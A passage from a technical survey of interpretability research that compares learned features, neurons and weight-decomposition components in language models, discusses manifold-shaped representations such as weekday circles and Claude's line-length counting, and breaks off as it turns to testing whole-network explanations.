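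Another reply is that a probe can only find what a researcher thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The attribution graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose its rhyme when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing these features, or adding features for a different word, changed how likely the model was to end the line with each word. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they investigated.

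## Are neurons or weight components better units than learned features?

A sparse autoencoder learns from one layer's activations, without any information about how later layers use them. In January 2025, two interpretability researchers argued that this causes many of its problems. They distinguished features of the activations, which give the shortest description of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which are the ones its later layers compute with. Features of the model should also make the diagram of causes and effects across the whole network as simple as possible. The researchers expected methods that study each layer in isolation to find mostly features of the activations.

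### Structure that later layers ignore

One of their examples is a layer that computes x². ReLU neurons can only approximate this, by adding up straight pieces. The original example has ten neurons, but three are enough to show the problem:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

For x = 3, the three neurons have activations of 3, 2 and 1, and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Between 0 and 3 the formula is exact at whole numbers and slightly too high elsewhere. At x = 2.5, for example, it gives 6.5 instead of 6.25.

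The next layer uses only this weighted sum, so only the direction (1, 2, 2) matters, but nothing in the activations distinguishes it from other directions. As x changes, the activations trace a bent line. A sparse autoencoder might describe this line with accurate entries such as "x is between 1 and 2", but the network never uses them separately. In a large layer, thousands of these calculations may overlap. A researcher would then find many directions that almost make sense, with very complicated connections to the next layer.

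The strongest objection in the discussion that followed was that a dictionary can be useful even if it breaks the computation down differently from the model. Suppose a model uses "red" and "square" separately, but a dictionary has entries for "red square" and "red circle". A researcher can combine the effects of the two entries to get the effect of "red", and people may find the dictionary's entries easier to understand.

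The two researchers replied that one could defend plain neurons in the same way. The neurons' activations describe a layer without error, and every feature of the model is some combination of them. The whole task is to find the right combinations, and if that requires information from later layers, then studying one layer's activations was not enough.

### Splitting the weights

Their alternative was to take apart the weights, which contain the entire computation and stay the same for every input. The difficulty is that weights don't come in obvious parts. Parameter decomposition looks for components of the weights that meet four requirements, which Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire or the training programme MATS, set out as follows:

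1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. As few components as possible matter for any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the other components, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Under the third requirement, components can matter even when their effects cancel out. Suppose component A raises a score by 3 and component B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a weaker test would treat both as unnecessary. But removing only one changes the score by 3, so both matter under the third requirement.

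The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, gave every component its own full set of weight matrices. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes this as very expensive and instead splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Given an activation h, the first piece computes v₁·h, multiplies u₁ by this value, and adds the result to the matrix's output. The dot product is a weighted sum, as in a linear probe, but the piece also has an output direction. It therefore specifies what the network reads from the activation and what it does with that value, whereas a probe specifies only what can be read.

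These methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models. The stochastic version removes random amounts of the supposedly unnecessary pieces during training. Researchers also applied it to one layer of GPT-2 Small, but no one had checked how well it held up against the most damaging removals. Goodfire's version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for those removals.

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, which exclude the token vectors, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up being used, and on average 205 mattered for each token. The table shows how well the pieces predict text. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

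| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Those that matter, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 reached about 10% on the same measure while replacing only one layer. GPT-4 is far larger, though, so the comparison is rough.

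The pieces clearly don't yet meet the third requirement as stated, although they come closer when the search for damaging removals is short. After 20 steps of searching, the gap between the two models' predictions (the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical) was 0.83. It was 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues note, however, that complete robustness may not be desirable.

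VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The strict requirement explains why. If the method divided one piece into ten narrow ones and marked only one of them as necessary for each input, the test would turn some of the other nine back on, and their combined output would be too large.

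Weight components also help with attention, which attribution graphs take as given. An attention score compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from an earlier one. If h₁ and h₂ are the two tokens' activations, then, leaving out the effect of their distance and a constant factor, the score is a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = Σ (v_c·h₁)(u_c·u_d)(v_d·h₂)

Here c is a piece of the query matrix and d is a piece of the key matrix. The first and last factors depend on the tokens, while the middle one is a fixed measure of how strongly the two pieces interact. In the second layer, for example, one query piece responds to forms of "to be" and one key piece responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Every query and key piece that the researchers examined in this layer spanned more than one attention head, so studying one head at a time would have missed part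 of each.

This includes a rule for combining the findings, which a list of probes lacks. But the evidence comes from a very small model. VPD's advantage over transcoders in balancing sparsity and accuracy also disappeared when both had the same training objective. Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of v·h.

Knowing the weights isn't enough either. Another participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that someone might know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still be unable to judge whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

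### The return to neurons

Neurons were the obvious units to start with because using them requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers largely gave up on them because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A well-known example, from *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* probed seven language models for more than 100 features. It found many features spread over combinations of neurons in early layers, but also found neurons in middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single feature.

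*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread the evidence. The essay recalls two discouraging results from 2023. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

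Cammarata's new estimates are for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, after one of them has passed through a nonlinear function:

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, gates a second factor that can be positive or negative, so a neuron can be strongly active in either direction. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles. In preliminary audits, Cammarata found a single main job for about 90% of poles, though many of these also respond to a few related things, which the essay calls offshoots. About 7% of poles combine two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain another 2% to 4%.

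These offshoots are central to the argument. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Cammarata's view, the neuron expanded step by step, each time to something related. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Under superposition, a network would store such things together simply because they rarely interfere.

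The essay makes a similar case for InceptionV1, an image model in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions were coarser, such as one that responded to many kinds of car, but they didn't combine unrelated things.

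The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so the result depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. Researchers can also often find a connection between two topics after seeing both. The growth of a neuron during training is better evidence, because it shows that the connection existed before anyone looked for it. The 1.7% and 90% figures don't measure an improvement in neurons' interpretability, because the models, tools and criteria all changed.

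### Predicting a neuron's activity

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block is divided into many small blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at every step raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

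In Goodfire's four-layer model, the same 2.9% rise would bring the loss from 2.71 to about 2.79, a level the model had reached somewhere between 27% and 82% of the way through its training. The weak activations therefore matter little for most predictions, but their total effect may not be trivial.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" by which earlier parts of the network caused them and how later parts used them. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

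AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** Given the description, a language model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. These estimates repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that was possible to repair.
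- **Writing:** The descriptions helped to produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most informative of these tests because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. Random text is an easy comparison, since few random passages mention Colorado or anything like it. The 73% also applies only to repairing one neuron while the rest of the network works normally. If researchers replaced every neuron with a simulation, the errors would probably build up from layer to layer, as they do when transcoders replace all of a model's MLP blocks.

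### What a neuron adds to the stream

A description of when a neuron is active covers only its input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project for Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked at the neuron's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap studied how that vector affects the words the model produces.

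They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. To build the lens for layer ℓ, researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream at that layer affects the final layer. They average the result over many tokens and texts to get one matrix, J_ℓ. A vector d in layer ℓ then gives each word in the vocabulary the score

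score(word) = u_word · (J_ℓ d)

where u_word contains the output weights for that word. If d is a neuron's output vector, the words with the highest scores are the ones that the neuron typically makes more likely.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a neuron that pushes the output toward "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention "John".

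Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out, so they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

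The lens gives an average, so it can miss what a neuron does in a particular text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens add very noisy values to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. The lens also translates every effect into words, so it may be less informative about neurons that prepare information for later layers, such as what attention should look for.

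Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. An ordinary probe can therefore still be the better tool for detecting a known property, even if neurons better explain what the model does.

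### Circuits made of neurons

We can know what individual neurons do without knowing how they work together. The research organisation Transluce began to study this in November 2025. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the published version of that work. It examines how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

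About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs when every other neuron was fixed at its average activity. Fixing those 200 at their averages instead removed nearly all of the difference.

Earlier studies had concluded that neuron circuits were much larger than circuits of learned features. According to Arora and colleagues, many of those studies used the output of the MLP block, after it has mixed its neurons together, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. They also used a less accurate method to estimate how much each part contributes. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before mixing and a more accurate method, neuron circuits were about as small as those from sparse autoencoders.

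The number of connections was harder to reduce. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the difference in scores. A circuit with few neurons can still be too complicated for a person to follow.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku found the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and hand-picked 23 with particularly clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capital of a different state.

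Changing the strength of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These interventions support the researchers' account of the 23 neurons, but not of the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### More neurons in larger models

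Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many of the most active neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The table shows the results for dense models, which use all of their neurons for every token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
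|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons that the model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number to explain for each token still rose steeply.

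Goodfire's results may also look tidy partly because of which neurons were counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but removed none from another expert, which is always active. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons if that expert is included. Ranking all of these neurons together lowered the required share to 12%.

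Routing could also explain why the neurons look specialised. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will look specialised even if they would respond to many other things. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within these groups. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, because its choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai had not yet run this test on it.

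The count of 286,000 neurons is consistent with Cammarata's estimate, because a model could use a huge number of neurons that each have one function. It is also consistent with the circuit of 200 neurons. For that circuit, Arora and colleagues measured one difference between two words and kept the other neurons at their averages, which preserves much of what the sentences have in common. The count of 286,000 is for predicting ordinary text of every kind, with all the other neurons set to zero.

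### Clear neurons and crowded connections

Perhaps neurons are easy to interpret even though the residual stream is not. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, so compression is more necessary there. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

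Linsefors, also an author of the VPD study, adds that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. The four-layer model has 12,288 MLP neurons, but the whole network, including attention, used only about 10,000 pieces. If the MLP blocks stored many more features than they have neurons, we would expect more pieces. But this count could be too low, since some pieces seemed to do two jobs.

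Even if Linsefors is right, the connections would still be hard to read. One can estimate how strongly neuron A affects a later neuron B by multiplying A's output vector with B's input weights. In a crowded stream, this product is rarely zero, even for unrelated neurons. Two random directions in a stream of 5,000 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.014. One accidental connection of that size hardly matters, but a late neuron receives the combined output of a huge number of earlier ones, so the accidental effects can add up.

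Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They regard neurons as polysemantic, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Even a perfect set of features would have misleading connections, because the features communicate through the same narrow residual stream. Some large connections may never matter because the two parts they join are never active together.

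### What a list of 286,000 facts explains

If all 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token had accurate one-sentence descriptions, a person spending ten seconds on each would need about 33 days without a break to read them. AI agents could read them much faster, so the length of the list may not be the main obstacle.

If the list included the neurons' activations and output vectors, it would show how much each neuron directly pushed the model towards one word or another, but not why those neurons were active together or what would have happened if one of them had been inactive. Someone could find out by rerunning the network's arithmetic, but then the explanation would come from the weights, and the descriptions would only give the neurons names.

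The three neurons that compute x² are a small example of the same gap. "Active when x is above 0", "active when x is above 1" and "active when x is above 2" accurately describe the neurons and would each pass Goodfire's prediction tests, but they omit the weights 1, 2 and 2, which produce the squaring. A reader who notices that these weights make the slope 1, then 3, then 5 understands what the layer does and can predict how a fourth neuron should continue the pattern.

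Neurons have an advantage over learned features because they are the network's own parts, so a list of them leaves no unexplained error. But they are not always easier to label, as Shabalin and Piotrowski showed by comparing them with transcoder features. The advantage of weight components is that each includes an output as well as an input, and that they cover attention. However, nobody has yet shown that they work in a large model.

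All of these units still require long lists. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls the original hope that interpretability would explain unexpected behaviour and perhaps help anticipate it in future models. Researchers describe single neurons using text they already have, but unexpected behaviour may depend on combinations that never occurred in that text. The six groups in the Dallas circuit are more useful for this purpose than the 257 separate neurons, because they let a researcher predict that weakening "Texas" will change which capital the model names.

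## What if the representation is not made of separate features?

Analyzing a network in terms of neurons, learned features or weight components means dividing it into separate parts. But some properties, such as numbers or days of the week, have many values with a fixed relation to each other. A network may represent these values together, as points on a curve or surface, called a manifold, that takes up several dimensions. Separate probes can detect every point on the manifold without revealing how the points are arranged.

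### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network represents the day of the week with two numbers, and the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A probe for Monday can use Monday's point as its weights and −0.8 as its constant. The weighted sum w·h is 1 for Monday, about 0.62 for the two days next to it on the circle, and lower for the rest, so the answer is yes only for Monday. Probes for the other six days can be built the same way.

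All seven probes are also perfect whichever days are neighbours, in all 360 possible orders around the circle. There are 5,040 ways to put seven days in seven places, but turning or flipping the circle doesn't change which days are neighbours, so that total counts each order 14 times.

Now suppose the network has to find the day that comes m days later. If the days are in calendar order, it can turn the circle by m sevenths of a full turn, whatever day it starts from. A single 2 × 2 matrix does this. The method requires every day to be the same number of places from the following day, which is true of only three orders:

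| Places from one day to the next | Order around the circle |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

In the other 357 orders, no matrix can add m days, because any matrix that permutes the seven points keeps neighbours next to each other. The network would need something more like a lookup table.

A researcher could discover the order of the days from the angles between the seven probes' weights, but the seven findings of the form "this direction signals Monday" don't include it. Even if the days are in the right order, a network might add days in some other way, as the Pizza networks do with numbers.

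### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues define features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Roughly, a feature is multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. In their example, latitude and longitude can be split into two independent features, but a circle can't, because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

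They looked for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder entries that had similar directions. In GPT-2, they found groups in which the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for weekdays and months.

They then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing. So a model can have the circles and still be unable to calculate with them.

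In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle carries the information these models use about the day. But swapping one day's point for another's would work equally well with the days in any of the 360 possible orders around the circle, so the experiment can't show that the models rotate the circle.

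Llama-3.1-8B apparently adds months and weekdays as ordinary numbers rather than using a circle. Feucht and colleagues, who discovered this, also looked for a circle at the last token, where the model does the addition. The answer began to emerge by layer 18, but their probes could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25.

The positions between the days on the circle may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by a similar amount to the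 clock times.

They also intervened on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported smooth changes, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to that paper's interventions being close to the output. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, seven binary features describe most of what this representation stores. But weekdays are already separate things,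 so a quantity with many closely spaced values is a better test.

### How Claude measures a line of text

In text with a fixed line width, a new line starts wherever the next word wouldn't fit. To predict these line breaks, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input doesn't include the length of each token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

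After layer 1, a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count, but the model doesn't seem to store the count along a single direction. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions.

A curve is a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction and putting all the counts on one straight line. Separate directions would use 150 dimensions of the residual stream. A straight line would require very long vectors to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. The model also uses rotation to compare the count with the text's line width, and a straight line can't be rotated within one dimension.

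The model stores the width on a second curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Circles give a simplified picture of the comparison. Suppose a count of i lies at angle iθ and a width of k at angle kθ, with θ small enough that 150 steps don't complete the circle. An attention head that compares the two directly gives the score cos((k − i)θ), which is highest when the line is already full. If the head first turns the count by another 5θ, the score becomes

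cos((k − i − 5)θ)

This is highest when five characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 120 characters wide. The real curves are not plain circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do the same thing. Each head lines up every count with a slightly larger width, so it attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

One head isn't enough, because its output can be similar for different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters from the end. The model combines several heads with different offsets, and their sum distinguishes all the distances that matter. It then has to check whether the next word fits. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a plane can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this plane predicted line breaks with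 a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Interventions support this account. The researchers could change whether the model started a new line by replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count. Removing that part worsened predictions of line breaks much more than it worsened other predictions.

The account also led to a prediction about mistakes. Some of the heads that count characters also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect. A few caused serious disruption, and most of those were also related to code or used as separators.

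Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching, but made little progress. They were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. Learned features showed them which quantities to look for.

### Points in a triangle

A shape can also represent how likely several possibilities are. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with hidden states. An ideal observer can't see the current state, but can calculate the probability of each state from the sequence so far. With three states, every set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state and the centre means all three are equally likely.

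For one such process, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers calculated this pattern in advance, then found a close copy of it in a two-dimensional projection of the residual stream.

Three binary probes for "this state is the most likely one" would divide the triangle into three regions. They would give the same yes-or-no answers for probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), losing a difference that can lead to quite different predictions. Linear probes with numerical outputs would recover the exact point, so the representation is still linear. But even the exact point doesn't show how the network updates the probabilities after each token.

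### Covering a curve with local features

One reply is that a list of features can describe any curve if there are enough features and each covers a short stretch. In Claude, ten learned features cover the curve that represents the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The curve reconstructed from these features follows the real one closely, with slight bends near each feature.

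This keeps nearly all the information about the count. Even if we ignore the strengths, ten features with either one or two neighbours active at a time give 19 different patterns, enough to locate the count within about eight characters. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to predict the exact count had a typical error of about five characters.

Describing the count by separate features lengthens the explanation of what the model does with it. If ten features covered the count and another ten covered the line width, describing one attention head would take a table of 100 interactions between pairs of features. Every entry could be correct, but the table wouldn't show that they all follow from one rotation, or what would happen at a width nobody had tested. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden a "complexity tax". They still regard the description by features as true, and point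 out that finding the curves took a lot of work and was feasible because the quantities were simple numbers. They relied on features alone to explain how the model chooses the next word.

Local features are also hard to label. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on artificial text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the study on open models, found that automatic labels often missed the features' role in counting.

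Sparse autoencoders don't always divide a curve this neatly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two solutions. A few features could span the subspace that contains the whole curve and all stay active along it, or each feature could cover its own stretch. In Llama-3.1-8B they found an untidy mixture, in which many overlapping features shared each curve. On the curve for years, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

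Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why retraining a sparse autoencoder gives different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. It could also explain why changing a single feature often works badly, because the change pushes the activation off the curve. But the divisions aren't always arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count in very similar ways.

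### Methods that look for shapes

Some newer methods search for curves and subspaces directly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a probe that doesn't fix in advance what it has to predict. An ordinary numerical probe for a song's release year z predicts z itself from the activation x. Modell's probe looks for the smooth function f of the year that is easiest to predict, by minimising the average of

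(f(z) − w·x − b)²

with penalties that limit the complexity of the fit. To prevent the trivial answer f = 0, f must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The probe then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For weekdays in calendar order around a circle, it should find a sine and a cosine. A further regression finds the direction u that goes with each function, which gives the curve

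φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied this to Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. After a rotation to make the functions easier to interpret, the time functions roughly separated the decades, and many of the place functions picked out single states. The predictions were far from perfect, explaining 34% to 44% of the variation in the five rotated time functions on new titles.

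Adding the curve's vector for a chosen year to the activation made the model more likely to give a release date near that year. This worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 on. So the model seems to use something on or near this curve. But the method needs labels, and possibly tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

Bhalla and colleagues avoid labels by grouping the features of a sparse autoencoder according to when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, then fit a model from physics, the Ising model, to the probability of each pattern s:

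p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j. Features that cover different stretches of one curve are rarely active together, so a strongly negative J can indicate that they belong to the same curve. In a test with known groups for colours, days and temperatures, grouping features by J worked much better than comparing their directions, the method Engels and colleagues had used to find their circles.

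The method recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because it fails when features respond to several things. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into many regions and finds a few directions of variation within each one, instead of starting with a dictionary of directions.

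### Strong and weak signals

All these methods depend on how visible a property is in the activations, which can be a poor guide to how much it matters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that had to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about its input. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to answer one, while the other required a highly nonlinear calculation. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs.

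In the last layer before the output, both answers played the same role, since the network read each one with a weighted sum and a threshold. Yet the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. A method that finds the directions of greatest variation would show the easy answer clearly and almost miss the hard one. Sparse autoencoders could have a similar problem, because they are trained to reproduce as much of the activation as possible.

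Some of this bias comes from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard question first. Hard questions can also have several solutions that divide the inputs differently, which spreads their signal over more dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, also confirmed in some cases that the network used these representations.

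The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question. Networks trained on several hard questions looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption as an extreme case, in which a computer calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone studying the patterns inside the machine would learn almost nothing about what it is calculating.

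An ordinary linear probe has an advantage here because, given labels for the hard question, it can find the right direction even if that direction accounts for only 5% of the variation.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

There may also be no simple structure to find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activity also forms a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds the image step by step.

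One of the networks came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which images evolved over many generations without a fixed goal. The researchers trained the other with gradient descent, the standard method, to produce the same image. The evolved network used its parts in an orderly way, and varying a single weight tended to change the picture in a meaningful way. The trained network had what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces do the same job in different places, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture also changes unrelated ones.

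For example, a network can draw a symmetrical picture of a skull using one neuron that responds equally to the left and right sides. Another network could learn each half separately and produce exactly the same picture. A probe for "this pixel is part of the skull" could succeed on both, but only the first network has a short explanation for the symmetry. For the second, a long list of separate findings might be the best description.

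Kumar and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about large models, and their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single image. They suggest, for example, that a model's knowledge of how to add numbers might be fractured. Feucht and colleagues found the opposite, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting the model's 28 shared addition neurons to zero reduced its accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When they instead kept those neurons and removed all the others in the same layer, accuracy fell only to 86%.

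## How could an explanation of a whole network be tested?

Removing neurons and measuring accuracy, as Feucht and colleagues did, can test an explanation of one task in one layer. Researchers have proposed several general tests for explanations of whole networks, and these differ in how easily a wrong explanation can pass. The weakest tests compare only outputs, while the strictest check whether the explanation helps to prove or predict something about the network.

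### Imitating the outputs

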